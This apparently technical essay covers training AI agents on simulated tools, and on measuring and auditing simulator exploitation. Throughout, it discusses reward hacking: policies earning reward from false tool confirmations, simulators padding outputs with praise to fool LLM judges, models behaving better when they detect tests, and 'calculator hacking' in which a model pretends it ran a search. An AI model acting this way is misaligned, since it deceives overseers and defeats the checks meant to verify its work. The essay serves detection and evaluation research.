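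A developer therefore can't rely on one real test just before the step at which hacking took over in an earlier run. Changing the set-up also shifts the onset. In Deng and colleagues' runs, hacking tended to take over sooner when the policy made more attempts per task, and putting easy tasks first also led to an early onset. A policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner.

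The runs averaged about 232 steps, so a real test every 100 steps would have produced only two or three readings in a typical run. Testing every 25 steps would produce about nine. A developer can run fewer real tests by saving a checkpoint every 25 steps but testing only some of them at first. If the gap is small at step 100 and large at step 200, the developer can test step 150, then step 125 or 175. A sudden jump in simulated success, which takes few resources to measure, is also a good reason to run a real test early.

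A test with 400 real attempts per checkpoint has a good chance of detecting an exploit when 10% of attempts use it. Waiting until half the attempts use it would be much too late, because the replay gap would already have grown by about 50 points if all of those attempts failed on the real tools.

SimHack is a statistical model that predicts the onset before training begins. For each task, it tracks the probabilities that the policy will solve the task properly, use the loophole or do neither, and learns from earlier runs how training changes these probabilities. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for a larger model with an average error of 11.3%, which was more accurate than using five actual runs of the larger model.

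Similar predictions could help developers schedule tests for simulator exploitation, but the method requires labels showing which attempts used a loophole. Deng and colleagues knew the loopholes in advance and wrote programs to detect them. Developers usually don't know how a model will exploit simulated tools, so they would have to label attempts by replaying them on the real tools.

Variation between runs also limits what a comparison of two training methods can show. Zeng and colleagues describe no repeat runs for either temperature in the LOGIGEN experiment. If the timing of user-simulator hacking varies as much as it did in the coding runs, the high-temperature run may have avoided a fall only because training ended before one began.

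## Comparing agents trained on simulated tools with agents trained on real ones

Replays and checkpoint curves follow a single policy that trains in the simulator. A developer can also train two copies of a model, one on simulated tools and one on real tools, and then test both on real tools. The comparison shows whether simulated training helped and whether real training would have helped more, but not how much of the simulated reward was false.

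### The design

The developer compares the starting model with a copy trained in the simulator and, where feasible, a copy trained on the real tools. All of them attempt the same held-out tasks with real tools, and each agent's score is its success rate. The simulator-trained agent's score minus the starting model's is the real gain from simulated training. Its score minus the real-trained agent's shows how much better or worse the agent performs after training in the simulator instead of on the real tools.

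The second difference reflects the tools alone only if everything else matches, including the training tasks, the number of attempts, the grader and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Each kind of training also needs several runs, because results can vary a lot between runs. Some developers will prefer to match cost instead of the number of attempts. Simulated attempts are usually cheaper, so an equal budget buys more of them. Developers can use that comparison to decide which kind of training to pay for, but it no longer isolates the effect of simulator errors.

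Neither difference includes simulated success. Suppose training in either of two simulators raises a refund agent's real success from 48% to 60%, but the trained agent's simulated success is 62% in one and 80% in the other. The design gives both simulators the same result, although the fresh-run gap is 2 points for the first and 20 for the second. To measure the gap, the developer also has to run the trained agent on the test tasks in the simulator.

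### Simulation with and without control instructions

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports several comparisons of this kind. In one, the Qwen team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to use software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The team's own simulator answered the model's calls during training. The team built the training tasks from stronger models' successful attempts on real tools.

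For one agent, the simulator also received control instructions for each task. These specified when to return an error or withhold a result, and what final state would count as success. The other agent's simulator did not receive them. The team tested both agents on Tool Decathlon and MCPMark, two benchmarks that execute the tool calls and check the results with programs.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
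|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

*PhGPO* (Li et al.) reports that Tool Decathlon has 108 tasks, so the fall of 0.9 points is one task and the gain of 3.7 points is four. Chance could easily account for either. The MCPMark gain is about 15 tasks out of 127, which is harder to attribute to chance. It was largest on database tasks, while scores did not change on GitHub tasks or on those that use Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser.

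The team attributes the poor result without control instructions to the simulator having too little information to respond faithfully, which made the training signal too noisy. The agent could also have learned actions that succeed in the simulator but that real tools reject, or it may have learned little even in the simulator. Measuring its simulated success on held-out tasks before and after training would help to separate these possibilities. The control instructions also both gave the simulator more information about what should happen and made the tasks harder. Training a third agent with the extra information but without the injected errors would show which of these changes mattered.

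In another experiment, the team trained an agent in 4,000 simulated environments modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and changed only the simulator. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the agent's score on QwenClawBench went from 47.9 to 47.8. With a model the team had trained to simulate environments, it rose to 55.0. The choice of simulator therefore seems to affect real results a great deal, though the better simulator could have helped either because it had fewer exploitable errors or because its outputs were more informative.

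### An agent that learned to open more pages

The Qwen team's search experiment compares training on a simulated tool with training on the real one. WideSearch is a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in tables with facts from the web. Its main score, item F1, falls when the agent enters wrong cells or leaves cells out.

The agent trained in 1,000 invented worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. One contained a ranking of the 2029 smartphone market, with real brands and nonexistent models. Because the facts are invented, the agent has to search for them instead of answering from memory. Nobody can replay these attempts on the live web, because the pages don't exist there, so testing the agent with real tools requires fresh runs.

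The agent's WideSearch score rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A second agent, which started from the same model and trained with a live search engine, reached 45.6. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, so the live-trained agent might have caught up later.

The two agents also learned to use their tools differently. Both cut their searches from about 5 per attempt to about 3.5, but the simulator-trained agent increased its page extractions, which fetch the full text of a page, from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt, while the live-trained agent reduced them to 1.5. They diverged because the team had instructed the simulator to write search snippets that "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open the page. Real snippets often contain the answer.

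Opening more pages might be a useful skill. An agent that fills in a large table probably misses details if it relies on snippets, and the agent that opened more pages scored higher. But the live-trained agent improved by more than 11 points while opening fewer pages. The simulator-trained agent also makes about 7.5 calls per attempt, compared with 5 for the live-trained agent. Some of its extra calls may fetch text it has already seen in a snippet.

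The scores alone can't show whether the extra reading explains the simulator-trained agent's advantage, because the two agents also differed in what they trained on. A developer could test this by limiting that agent to 1.5 extractions per attempt on the live web. If its score fell towards 45.6, the extra reading was helping, but if it stayed near 50, the advantage came from something else. Counting extractions during live tests would also help, because an agent that opens four pages in the simulator may open fewer on the real web once it can see that a snippet is enough.

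Strictly speaking, the habit of opening pages counts as simulator exploitation, because training strengthened it through a difference between simulated and real snippets. The case is deliberate, and it is mild because opening a page also works on the live web. The worst outcome is wasted calls, whereas a refund agent that skips the order lookup fails its task.

### What a gain on real tools rules out

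The Qwen team considers whether its tool-using agents had merely exploited quirks of the simulator or picked up answers leaked through the control instructions. It argues that "evaluation on out-of-distribution benchmarks in the real environment eliminates this concern". Out-of-distribution benchmarks contain tasks that differ in kind from the training tasks.

The reply is right about the test scores. MCPMark executes calls with real tools, so a simulator's false confirmation can't raise an agent's score there. Unless the 12.3-point gain was due to chance, the agent learned something in simulation that also works with real tools.

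But much of the simulated reward may still have been false. A real gain of 12 points could accompany a simulated gain of 12 points if the gap between the two stayed the same during training, or a simulated gain of 40 points if the gap grew by 28. In the second case, most of the apparent improvement would be false, but the benchmark score would be the same in both.

An average gain can also hide harm. Suppose customers misquote their order number in 5% of a shop's refund tasks. Training raises the agent's success rate by 10 percentage points on the other 95% of tasks and lowers it by 60 points on that 5%. Overall success still rises by 6.5 points, so the training run looks successful to the developer.

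Testing on unfamiliar tasks guards against memorised answers, but it makes this problem worse in one respect. A bad habit tied to the shop's refund tool will show up when the shop deploys the agent, but not in a test of calendars and file systems. To look for exploitation, the developer needs to test on the real versions of the tools the simulator imitated and include requests those tools reject.

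### When simulated training comes out ahead

In their Simia experiments, Li and colleagues also found that training on simulated tools worked better than training on real ones. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated transcripts. They then used reinforcement learning to train two copies of it on office tasks that involve one application, one with software simulated by o4-mini and the other with the real software. They tested both copies on real software, using tasks that involve two or three applications.

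| Agent | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Trained on real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Trained on simulated software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The leads are small in absolute terms. Nearly all the scores in the paper correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks, so simulated training probably led to about two more successes in one set and three more in the other.

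Li and colleagues attribute the lead to the simulator's error messages, such as the one about the lunch break, which gave the reason for a failure that the real software reported without explanation. Such explanations could well help an agent learn, and the simulator-trained agent evidently did not come to depend on them, because it did at least as well as the agent trained on real tools when both were tested with the terse messages. But a single example can't show that better messages produced the lead. In the simulated run, o4-mini also decided whether each attempt had succeeded. If the real run used the benchmark's own checks, the two agents differed in their grader as well as their tools. A direct test would add the same explanations to the real software's messages, retrain there, and see whether the lead disappears.

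*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to answer questions with a simulated search engine and tested them with Google. Agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator did about as well as agents trained with real search, and those trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator did better. For each query, the simulator is prompted to write five short documents, either useful or noisy. The chance of noisy documents rises during training, slowly at first, with a third of the increase complete by the halfway point. A live search engine doesn't offer this gradual increase in difficulty, which may explain the larger simulator's lead over real search.

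The simulator's prompt also contains the question and its correct answer. The simulator can therefore supply the answer even when the query is careless, whereas Google returns a helpful page only if the query is good enough to find one. An agent could earn reward this way without learning to write good queries. The results on Google show that any such habit did little harm to performance there, but they don't show how many of the simulated successes depended on it. Sun and colleagues describe only an exploit of the grader. They changed the scoring rule because the policy in early experiments wrote very long answers to improve its chance of including the right one.

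### Eighteen matched pairs

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, which presents the DreamGym simulator, has the widest comparison. It covers three small language models, two training algorithms and three environments, giving 18 pairs of agents. The agents trained in the real environments used 80,000 steps of interaction. Another set of agents was trained first in the simulator and then on 5,000 real steps. The table gives averages over the six agents in each group.

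| Environment | Simulator only | Real only | Simulator, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 63.9% | 69.5% | 70.9% |
| WebArena | 11.8% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

The paper describes simulated and real training as about equally effective in the first two environments. That description fits WebShop, but on ALFWorld the real-trained agent scored higher in all six pairs. On WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, the simulator-trained agents scored higher every time. Real training is a weak baseline there because the sites are hard to reset and agents rarely earn any reward. The paper's text reports scores above 30% for the simulator-trained agents on WebArena, but its results table lists scores between 9% and 15%.

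DreamGym gives its simulator-trained agents new tasks suited to their current ability, which the agents trained on real tools did not get. Without these tasks, one agent's WebShop score fell from 63.9% to 57.3%, while its counterpart trained on real tools scored 65.0%. The near-tie on WebShop is therefore partly due to the choice of tasks, and an agent trained with simulated tools alone might have scored lower. The simulator-trained agents did not interact with real tools during training, but the simulator had learned from recordings of real attempts.

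On ALFWorld, the 5,000 real steps raised the average by 7 points. They may have removed habits that worked only in the simulator, or the agents may have learned more. Testing the agents in the simulator before and after the real steps would help distinguish these explanations. If the real steps had removed exploits, simulated success should have fallen while real success rose.

### Whether a simulator has to be accurate

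Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* that a simulator need not reproduce the real world and that "reasonable and consistent interaction feedback is enough". In their system, TRUSTEE, an 8-billion-parameter model supplies everything outside the policy. Their example is the made-up Seattle weather report mentioned earlier, which is wrong but still teaches an agent to call the tool properly.

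Qwen3-8B improved on all six tests after training in an environment run by another copy of Qwen3-8B. The largest gain, from 39.9% to 46.4%, was on multi-turn conversations in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool calling. The other five gains were under 3 points, well within the margins of error. A version of the model with no training as an assistant went from 8% to 84% on one set of single-turn calls. Much of that gain probably came from learning to write calls in the expected format, which a model can learn even if the simulated tools' outputs are inaccurate.

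The argument works when the right next action doesn't depend on whether the output is true. An agent that receives a forecast should pass it on, whatever it is. When an agent handles a refund, the output determines what it should do next, and a false confirmation rewards it for skipping the lookup. The agent may still learn to format its calls properly in such a simulator, but it also learns to skip the lookup. TRUSTEE's training tasks each required one to three tool calls, mostly to web services. Tang and colleagues also tried the simulator on tools that change stored records, but for those they had a language model rate 100 transcripts instead of training an agent.

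Tang and colleagues also suggest how a model can learn from a copy of itself. The simulated tools and the grader are given the user's goal, while the agent has to find it out. When they hid the goal from the environment, the agent's score on multi-turn conversations fell from 46.4% to 43.0%. But access to the goal can also create false successes, because a simulated tool may return what the user needs in response to a call that did not request it, much as the ZeroSearch simulator can.

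The same score fell to 41.3% when a 397-billion-parameter simulator replaced the 8-billion-parameter one, although a smaller agent improved slightly. This is weak evidence that accuracy is unimportant, because the larger model also wrote the tasks and graded the attempts, and a larger model isn't necessarily a more accurate simulator. In the Qwen team's OpenClaw experiment, a model trained specifically to predict real outputs produced much better agents than a general-purpose one.

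Agents trained on simulated customer service may also lose other abilities. Tang and colleagues found that a released Simia agent scored 2.0% on the Berkeley conversations, compared with 39.9% for the model it was built from. The agent was trained with supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so the simulator may not be the cause. The same agent scored 35.1% on τ²-bench's retail tasks in Tang and colleagues' tests and 52.9% in Li and colleagues' tests. This difference of almost 18 points is larger than most of the effects in this area, so a simulator-trained agent from one paper can't be compared with a real-trained agent from another.

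### Testing without leaving the simulator

*PhGPO* (Li et al.) trains an agent to make long sequences of tool calls, using a simulator that returns stored outputs or has a language model write them. GPT-4o judges whether the agent completed the task, based on the task, the agent's calls and the final tool outputs. On Tool Decathlon, the 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 20.3% of tasks, compared with 18.9% for the best rival method.

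All the methods share one interface for executing calls, which suggests that the test outputs also come from the simulator. If so, the test can't reveal a gap between simulated and real success. GPT-4o is told to fail any result that the tool outputs don't support, but a false confirmation from the simulator would count as support. Using the same simulator for every method also doesn't make the comparison fair, because an agent trained in it has had the chance to learn its errors and a prompted agent has not.

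Their other measure compares the agent's choice of tools, step by step, with a reference solution. False outputs can't inflate this score directly, but it doesn't measure whether the calls would work. Tool Decathlon was built to run with real tools, and the Qwen team tested its agents that way. Running the PhGPO agent's test tasks with real tools and the benchmark's own checks would provide the real-tool results missing from the comparison.

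## Auditing transcripts for implausible tool outputs

A transcript contains every tool call and output, so a developer can search it for outputs that the real tool would not have produced. This kind of audit needs few real tool calls, covers attempts that nobody can replay, and can point to the error that a policy is exploiting. Its main weakness is that a false output can look exactly like a true one.

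### Signs of an impossible output

The table lists five signs, with examples from an invented shop.

| Sign | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Success on invalid arguments | The tool confirms a refund for an order that does not exist | The shop's table of orders |
| A record that contradicts an earlier output | An order has arrived at turn 3 and is awaiting dispatch at turn 7 | The transcript |
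| A change that never takes effect | The agent updates an address, and the next lookup returns the old one | The transcript, if the agent looks again |
| A leaked answer | A vague search returns the exact refund amount that the grader expects | The query and the reference answer |
| An identifier from nowhere | The agent uses a booking number that appears nowhere earlier, and the tool accepts it | The transcript and the starting records |

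An impossible output is reward-relevant if the attempt would have earned less reward with the correct output. An audit for exploitation needs to find these cases, which are probably a minority of impossible outputs.

Liu and colleagues tested seven models as tool simulators and give several examples. When a call to schedule a workout should have failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned "Workout scheduled successfully" but did not add a workout to the records, so the output showed both the first and third signs. When given a call to analyse Toyota's shares, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that it had analysed two stocks and included a full set of invented figures for Sony.

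In a third case, the records in DeepSeek-V3.2's prompt listed a task as in progress, but the model rejected a call to complete it on the grounds that it was "already completed". Two other models rejected the same call for different made-up reasons. Errors like these usually lower the policy's reward, so they matter less for exploitation.

Leaks are a particular risk when the simulator has access to the answer. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the search simulator's training prompts contain the question, its reference answer and an instruction not to reveal it. An auditor can search the outputs for that answer and flag cases where it follows a query too vague to have found it. A match alone is weak evidence of a leak, because a good query should lead to the answer.

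### Checks that a program can make

The strictest checks run in code. A program can compare each call with the tool's schema, the formal description of the arguments the tool accepts, and flag any invalid call that returned a success. It can also record every identifier and change in the transcript, then flag any call that uses an unknown identifier and any output that contradicts an earlier change.

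These checks are deterministic and easy to run on every transcript. They raise some false alarms because real tools do not always follow their documentation. For example, a real service might accept a call that its schema forbids. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected responses from more than 7,000 online services and had to filter out responses that contradicted the documentation.

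The Qwen team wrote programs of this kind to test simulators. One group of tests used real calls that had failed for a clear reason, such as deleting a missing file or writing to a read-only folder, and checked whether the simulator returned a suitable error. GPT-5.4 did best among 15 models both on tools that use the Model Context Protocol and on software engineering tasks, but it returned suitable errors for 84.5% of the invalid calls in the first group and only 65.4% in the second. The remaining outputs may include errors of the wrong kind as well as false successes.

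Even these programs were not sufficient on their own, so the team kept only those whose results agreed with a language model's comparison of simulated and real outputs, and added a language model to catch wrong outputs that the programs might accept. For instance, a program that looks for the word "error" would accept an output that mentions an error and then reports success.

### Comparison with the real response

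If the developer has a log of real calls, the auditor can compare the simulated output with what the real tool returned for the same call. Guo and colleagues used such pairs to train MirrorAPI, a 7-billion-parameter simulator, and to test it against other models. GPT-4o rated each simulated response from 1 to 10. The table gives average ratings for services that were not in MirrorAPI's training data.

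| Simulator | Calls that really succeeded | Calls that really failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| o1-preview, prompted | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| MirrorAPI | 6.9 | 8.3 |

o1-preview was the best simulator of successful calls but one of the worst at simulating failed ones. A developer who compared only successful calls would have chosen it, and perhaps trained an agent with a simulated tool that rarely reproduces failures correctly. The ratings don't separate false successes from badly worded errors, so they don't measure how often o1-preview confirmed a call that the real service had rejected.

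MirrorAPI's advantage probably comes from its training data, which included about 10,000 failed calls with missing or incorrect arguments. Error messages may also be easier to imitate because many services word them similarly. On a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap, MirrorAPI scored 90 on failed calls to unfamiliar services but only 36 on successful ones.

A simulator that handles failures badly doesn't necessarily make tasks easier. Guo and colleagues also ran several agents on 158 tasks with real tools, with tools simulated by GPT-4o, and with tools simulated by MirrorAPI. The agents did much worse with GPT-4o's simulated tools than with the real ones, and about the same with MirrorAPI's. But they had removed tasks whose real tools were unavailable, so the test contained fewer real failures than usual.

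MirrorAPI receives only the documentation and the current call. Comparing single responses works for weather reports and currency conversions, but it can't reveal a change that never takes effect. The auditor can find that error only by comparing two calls in the same attempt.

### Where simulated records go wrong

Liu and colleagues' EnvSimBench benchmark shows which calls deserve the closest attention. Its 400 calls come from 167 environments, and the models had the true records and the tool's code to work from. The next table gives the lowest and highest accuracy on the records among the seven models.

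| Items the call changes | Number of calls | Records exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

Accuracy is nearly perfect when a call changes nothing and falls sharply when it has to change several items. The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive changes. One call blocks a property's calendar for ten days, which takes ten nearly identical entries, and almost every model got it right. A larger test with 100 calls at each level showed the same pattern, with 1–6% right at five changes and 6–24% at seven. Letting the models reason before answering helped only slightly.

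Among calls that changed at least three items, only 23–28% of the failures involve a clock reading or another value generated when the code runs. Missing side effects are more common. When a call should have created a new record, such as an entry in a log of returned equipment, the models omitted it in 68–79% of the failures.

Readers often can't tell from the transcript that a simulated tool has updated records incorrectly. For calls that change five items, GLM-5 returned exactly the right message in 90% of cases but updated the records correctly in only 2%, so at least 88% of cases combined a correct message with incorrect records. In one example, a call to verify a one-time password should have updated five fields. Six of the seven models returned the correct message, but none updated all five fields correctly.

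An auditor should focus on calls that change several records at once, and on the next call that reads any of those records. If the policy never reads them, the developer can query the simulator after the attempt ends and compare the output with the changes the simulator confirmed earlier. The auditor should pay equal attention to calls that the real tool should reject, because many simulators used in training have neither the real tool's records nor its code.

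### Scoring by a language model

Few transcripts come with code or a log of real responses, so developers often ask a language model to judge the outputs. AgentWorldBench, the Qwen team's test of simulators, has one of the most detailed scoring schemes. It contains 2,170 steps from agents' work in seven kinds of environment. GPT-5.2 compares each simulated output with the real one and gives it 1 to 5 points on each of five dimensions:

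- **Format:** the output follows the tool's usual structure.
- **Factuality:** the facts it states are correct.
- **Consistency:** it agrees with itself and with earlier outputs.
- **Realism:** it behaves as the real tool did, for example by returning an error when the real tool did.
- **Quality:** it includes everything important without padding.

The main score is the average of the five, so it can hide the errors that matter most for exploitation. A false refund confirmation would lose points for factuality and realism, but it could still be well formatted, consistent and complete. If it scored 1 on the first two and 5 on the others, it would average 3.4, which is higher than the best simulator's average on the whole benchmark. An auditor should therefore check the factuality score separately. Simulators in general also scored lowest on factuality, whichever of three judges did the scoring.

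The judges require the result of a calculation to be exactly right, but a process number or timestamp only has to be possible. In simulated terminals, they are also lenient about files and software that existed before the session, because the simulator has no information about them. This is reasonable, but it excuses the kind of error that the refund agent exploits, since whether an order exists is also a fact from before the session. A judge with the real response can see that the payment system rejected the refund, whereas a judge with only the transcript has to decide whether the order number looks plausible.

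The team also tried using plausibility as a training signal, rewarding a simulator when a judge thought its output could have come from a real environment. Training barely converged, which the team attributes mainly to the judge rejecting too many good outputs. When a simulated output is almost identical to the real one, the judge has nothing to base a decision on, so its verdict is close to random. If eight equally good outputs receive four passes and four failures by chance, training makes four of them more likely and the other four less likely. The problem gets worse as the simulator improves, because more of its outputs are hard to tell from real ones.

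Scoring the five dimensions worked better, but simulators in training learned to exploit that too. They inserted praise into the tool outputs, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The judge gave these outputs higher scores although they were no more accurate. In response, the team based a tenth of the reward on programs that check the answer, required exact matches where only one answer is possible, and showed the judge only the predicted output.

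A simulator that has learned to add praise to its outputs may produce more false successes when agents later train with it, because agents' graders often check for a statement that an operation succeeded. Real tool outputs rarely include comments on how well their fields are filled in, so an auditor can search for outputs that do.

### Realism checks in auditing systems

Some systems that test models for bad behaviour also simulate tools, and their developers have built checks on how realistic the outputs look. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source system, one language model tests another in invented scenarios. The testing model writes the user's messages, makes up the tools and supplies their outputs. Anthropic has used Petri to help assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

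Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the testing model's turns. If a turn seems unrealistic, the testing model has to produce a new version before the model under test sees it. This is meant to keep the model under test from realising that it is being tested, since it might then behave better than usual. The avoidable clues Anthropic lists include inconsistent tool responses, implausible users and obvious traps. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 37%, and by 47% when combined with rewritten scenarios. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a separately documented version of the system, the filter is off by default. When turned on, it requires a realism score of at least 0.6 unless the user sets another threshold.

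Making tool outputs look real is a sensible goal for Petri because the scenario is fictional and there is no real database for them to contradict. When an agent trains for a job with real tools, simulated outputs can contradict a real database, and a filter like Petri's would probably miss a well-written false confirmation.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines how realistic Petri's coding tests look. A judge was shown one test transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked to identify the test. It chose wrongly in only 4.6% of pairs, compared with about 50% if it could not tell them apart at all. The error rate rose to 32.8% when the testing model could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

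OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used GPT-5.4 to simulate tools for about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second copy of GPT-5.4 compared a simulated continuation of each session with the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator was basic. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of past tool calls, and read-only access to network services.

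These resources probably made the outputs more accurate as well as more convincing. With the code available, for example, the simulator could run many commands and return the true result. But the comparison measures only how closely outputs resemble real ones, so a simulator that wrote a typical list of passing software tests would do well even if one of the tests had failed.

Williams and colleagues also found that a simulation can look real and still mislead. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of their simulated ChatGPT conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations. But when the team used the same simulation method to predict GPT-5.4's behaviour, they underestimated "calculator hacking" 21-fold. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team attributes the error mainly to differences between its test environment and the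 live system.

### What people can add

Human readers can notice patterns that no one thought to write an automated check for. Anthropic staff read Petri transcripts and found the testing model repeatedly doing things that would not happen in real use. They often fixed this by adding background to the scenario, so that the model had less to invent. However, when a tool confirms a refund, a human reader who can't look up the order is no better able to verify it than a language model.

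Human reviewers are most useful for measuring how well an automated judge works. They can insert known errors into clean transcripts, such as a confirmation in place of a rejection, and count how many the judge catches. If it catches 80 out of 100, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. This is quicker than reading unflagged transcripts to find what the judge missed, because nearly all of them will be fine. It works only if the inserted errors resemble the ones that training produces, so reviewers can base them on false successes they have already confirmed.

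To measure false alarms, the developer can run the judge on transcripts from real tools, where every flag is a mistake. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes labelled real coding sessions as tests, often with high confidence. In pairs of real transcripts, it rated those with harmful requests as more likely to be tests. A judge of tool outputs could have similar biases, for instance against large refunds or unusual error messages.

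### Most flags will be false

Impossible outputs that affect the reward may be rare, in which case most of the transcripts flagged by even a good judge will be false alarms. For example, if 2% of 10,000 transcripts contain such an output, a judge that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 160 transcripts correctly and 490 wrongly.

| | Impossible output | No impossible output | Total |
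|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags, about one in four, are correct. Catching every impossible output would raise that share to 29%, while reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%. The strict checks are therefore valuable even though they cover fewer kinds of error.

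A false alarm rate of 5% per transcript is also harder to achieve than it sounds. If a transcript has 20 tool outputs and the judge assesses each one separately, it must wrongly flag no more than about one output in 400 to meet that rate.

The flags are still useful, because the developer now has 650 transcripts to check instead of 10,000. Replaying the flagged attempts on the real tools, where possible, will confirm many of the real cases. The developer can also estimate how common impossible outputs are without checking every flag:

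true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the estimate is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%. When the true rate is low, a small error in the false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the developer assumed a false alarm rate of 6% instead of 5%, the same flags would give an estimate of 0.7%.

### Comparing flag rates

Exploitation raises reward, so the auditor should look mainly at attempts that earned it. Suppose 10,000 attempts contain 200 impossible outputs, and the half that earned reward contain 180 of them. A random sample of 1,000 rewarded attempts would then contain about 36 impossible outputs, compared with about 20 in a sample of the same size from all attempts. The best places to look are tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, because a success there has the largest effect on training.

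The developer can run the same judge on the unrewarded attempts for comparison. It would flag 7.7% of the rewarded attempts and 5.3% of the unrewarded ones. Subtracting one rate from the other nearly cancels out the false alarms and leaves a difference of 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. The developer can therefore see, before confirming any flags, evidence suggesting that impossible outputs are more common in rewarded attempts.

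The comparison assumes that false alarms are equally common in successful and failed attempts. However, successful attempts may contain more tool calls, and each call gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Comparing attempts at the same task removes differences in difficulty, and hiding the reward from the judge prevents it from treating success itself as suspicious.

As with the replay gap, growth during training is better evidence of exploitation than the level at one checkpoint, so the developer has to run the same judge on several checkpoints. In the earlier refund example, the share of simulated successes that failed on replay rose from 12% at the start to 40% at step 500. If each of these attempts contained an impossible output, the judge's flag rate among successes would depend heavily on what it could see:

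| Judge | Start | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Can look up orders, catches 80% | 14% | 35% |
| Sees only the transcript, catches 10% | 5.6% | 7.0% |

Both judges wrongly flag 5% of the other successes. The first judge would make the change obvious, but the second would show a rise of 1.4 points, which a developer could easily dismiss as chance even though false successes had more than tripled.

The false alarm rate can also change during training, because later checkpoints make different calls and may get unusual but correct outputs from the tools. Running each checkpoint on a few hundred tasks with real tools and giving the transcripts to the same judge will reveal a large change in the rate.

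## Telling exploitation from other causes of a gap

A policy that has exploited nothing can still show a gap between simulated and real success, and a policy can exploit its training without causing one. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to change one suspected cause at a time and measure again.

### Gaps without exploitation

Real tools time out, change their inputs and have confusing names. If the simulator leaves these problems out, agents will do worse on the real tools whether or not they have learned to exploit the simulator. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; also listed as *When Simulation Lies*) measured how much such problems matter. It tested 21 models on 199 tasks from five tool-calling benchmarks, and on versions of those tasks altered in 22 ways, each taken from a bug report or a published study.

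| What changes | Example | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The text the agent reads | The user's request contains a typo | Under 5 points |
| The set of tools | A second tool has the same name | 10–20 points |
| Information for choosing a tool ("reward-relevant") | The more expensive tool has "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |
| The tool's response ("transition") | The first call times out | About 30 points |

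Simulator exploitation can't explain these falls, because general-purpose models had them too. Qwen3-14B, for example, lost 46 points to misleading tool information and 25 to failed calls. The falls are larger than a developer would normally see, though, because the benchmark makes the first call fail on every task. If a real service timed out on 2% of first calls, the same weakness would lower the score by about 0.6 points. The benchmark also gives no credit to an agent that gives up after a refused login, although stopping may be sensible.

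The same results show that a gap can grow during training without exploitation. ToolRL is a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for choosing the right tool and arguments. The reward doesn't depend on what a tool returns, so a false output can't raise it. The table compares three models trained with ToolRL to their counterparts trained without it.

| Model | Accuracy on original tasks | Accuracy when the first call fails | Growth in the gap |
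|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% → 70% | 37% → 33% | 17 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 64% | 37% → 32% | 8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 63% | 34% → 33% | 12 points |

Chance could explain the smallest of these increases, but the gap grew for all three models. The likely reason is that they were never trained to recover from a failed call. In 47% of the trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's failures after an error, it made no second call, and it often told the user to try again later. A version trained by imitating examples, which involves no reward to exploit, had an even larger gap of 58 points.

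Resending a rejected call helps distinguish a timeout from exploitation. A valid call that timed out will usually work the second time, but a refund for a nonexistent order will fail again.

Deadlines can also cause a gap. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in a simulated smartphone, some of which had to be finished within a few minutes. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting succeeded on 34% of the timed tasks when its thinking time didn't count toward the deadline, but on none when it did. A tool simulator that pauses while the agent thinks would hide this weakness.

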